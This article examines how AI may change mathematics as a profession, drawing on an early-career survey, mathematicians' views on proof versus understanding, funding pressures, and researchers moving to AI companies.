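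In graduate school, the problem is a shortage of suitable beginner's projects. One respondent to the early-career survey wrote a first paper because an older student needed help with simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do them easily, but a newcomer would then miss the practice, the publication and the mentor. The respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could finish them. Supervisors would then have to accept slower results, and some already press for faster ones. Another student's adviser expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less time to learn slowly.

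Students also described effects on their own thinking. One had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments step by step and found that reading papers without it got harder each time. Another rarely got stuck any more but had missed some obvious ideas, explaining that after the model has offered five suggestions "it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". But a non-native English speaker could get questions answered at once instead of waiting to see an adviser. These are students' impressions of their own learning, not measurements, but they show how AI could make someone more productive and less well trained at the same time.

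Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the profession to change direction, not to become obsolete. They want universities to test understanding more directly, by judging students and job applicants through talks, discussions, oral exams and joint work, and relying less on papers. It is much harder to use AI to fake answers to an hour of questions at a blackboard than to fake a written proof. The drawback is the time this takes, since a committee can skim the publication lists of 300 applicants in a few days but can't talk to all of them at length.

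### Why mathematics could survive without human theorem provers

The best argument that mathematicians will still be needed is that their real goal has always been understanding rather than proofs. Williamson thinks this is true to a good approximation. Nobody can measure understanding directly, so for centuries mathematicians have measured it by proofs. This worked because people could rarely prove something they did not understand.

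The link between proving a theorem and understanding it had begun to weaken long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, but a computer had to check a huge number of cases. A more extreme example, from 2016, concerns triples such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, and nobody can learn much from reading it about why the colouring fails at 7,825.

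Proofs like this leave much of the work undone if mathematicians want to know why things are true. Williamson concludes that mathematicians must change their incentives to reward understanding, and he expects the change to be painful. Sergiu Klainerman thinks machine-found proofs could bring mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where computers already do much of the technical work and scientists look for the ideas that give it meaning.

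A second argument for needing mathematicians is that they choose which questions are worth asking. Lauren Williams told Johnson in June that people wrongly imagine mathematicians taking conjectures out of a box. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, she said, but it probably isn't an interesting question. Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought that his company's models did not understand why they were working on a problem and lacked "broader agendas".

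This is also why some mathematicians object to comparing mathematics with games. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that David Bessis criticized the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for treating mathematics as a closed system with rules, like chess or Go. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Mathematicians have no such rule for deciding whether a new definition is worth having, and they often make progress by changing the question.

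Others find the comparison with chess encouraging, because people still play and watch it although computers have been better for decades. Goforth's *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI* quotes a 2025 article in which Cepelewicz collected similar analogies. In one, mathematicians might become critics of AI proofs, just as English departments mostly employ people who study literature rather than write it. In another, they might be like pianists, who draw audiences with music that other people composed. Litt told Cepelewicz that research mathematics as people now practise it would in some sense end, but that this did not mean the end of mathematicians.

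### Why this may not save the profession

These are good reasons to do mathematics, but they leave open who will pay for it. Avigad finds chess "small comfort" because schools don't require children to play it for 12 years, and few people can make a living as chess tutors. He wrote in March that music and art may be better comparisons, but that they struggle for support too. He warned that "we are in for a rough time" if the best case for teaching mathematics is that people enjoy it.

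Universities and funding agencies have mostly paid for results. One respondent to the early-career survey imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI computing for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. The company selling the AI will say it is just as good, so somebody would have to persuade the administrator that the postdoc's understanding is worth the other $38,000. Another respondent doubted that anyone would fund the digestion of proofs on a large scale, and thought most of the talk about digestion came from tenured professors wondering what they would do once AI outclassed them at proving theorems.

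AI may also learn to explain mathematics. If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, then people must be involved, but only as learners. An AI tutor that could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to anyone with a good degree would spread understanding widely without employing any researchers. Some students already use AI this way, and one in the survey found it at least as helpful as an adviser. The value of human understanding is therefore a much stronger reason to expect people to keep doing mathematics than to expect them to keep being employed to do it.

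AI may also come to choose the questions. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security, says that AI has not yet developed new theories but confidently predicts that it will, and guesses that this will happen sooner rather than later. AI models have already ranked open problems by importance for OpenAI, although nobody has shown that they do this as well as experts. Venkatesh's argument still holds if the mathematics is meant for people, because people must then judge whether it was worth having. But that requires only some people who know enough to judge, perhaps far fewer than work in mathematics today.

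The most serious danger to the third claim is that too few people will learn enough to understand new work. One mathematician told Kakaes in April that AI might speed up established researchers but prevent "us from making more mathematical researchers". A commenter in the early-career survey expected collective understanding to decline even if AI could answer every mathematical question, because fewer people would study the subject and there would be less money for those who did. This could happen even if AI never became better than mathematicians at explaining or choosing, because it would be enough for students to believe that there will be no jobs for them.

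Some people would stay. One person in the survey wanted to understand mathematics whether or not a machine understood it better, and thought it inconsistent to call the subject beautiful and then quit because of AI. Another compared AI to calculators, which never stopped interested people from learning the mathematics behind the answers. Such people could keep mathematics alive as a pursuit. Without salaries, though, most would have much less time for it, and following current research takes years of full-time study.

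### Who has left so far

The clearest evidence of departures is individual cases. Of the fourteen mathematicians Kakaes quoted by name in April, two had taken leave from their universities to join AI companies, Ono at Axiom and Ernest Ryu at OpenAI. Ronen Eldan left the Weizmann Institute of Science for OpenAI, and Tsimerman went to Google DeepMind in the summer. These were established researchers whom companies wanted to hire, so their moves are weak evidence about the prospects of an average PhD student.

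Avigad wrote in August that young mathematicians had been leaving PhD programmes and postdocs for technology companies, but he gave no numbers. He said they left because mathematics departments ignored their work on AI and formal proof and gave no credit for computer science publications when hiring, not because AI had made mathematicians unnecessary. Many are sad to have left, he wrote, and mathematics needs them more than they need it. Universities could reduce such losses by changing how they hire.

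The survey measured intentions, and many people who say they may leave will stay. Even a large change would take years to show up in the total number of mathematicians. Suppose a country has 1,000 research mathematicians with 40-year careers, so that 25 retire and 25 start each year. If the number who start each year suddenly halves, 875 are left after ten years and 500 after 40. The change would show up much sooner in doctoral applications and first jobs.
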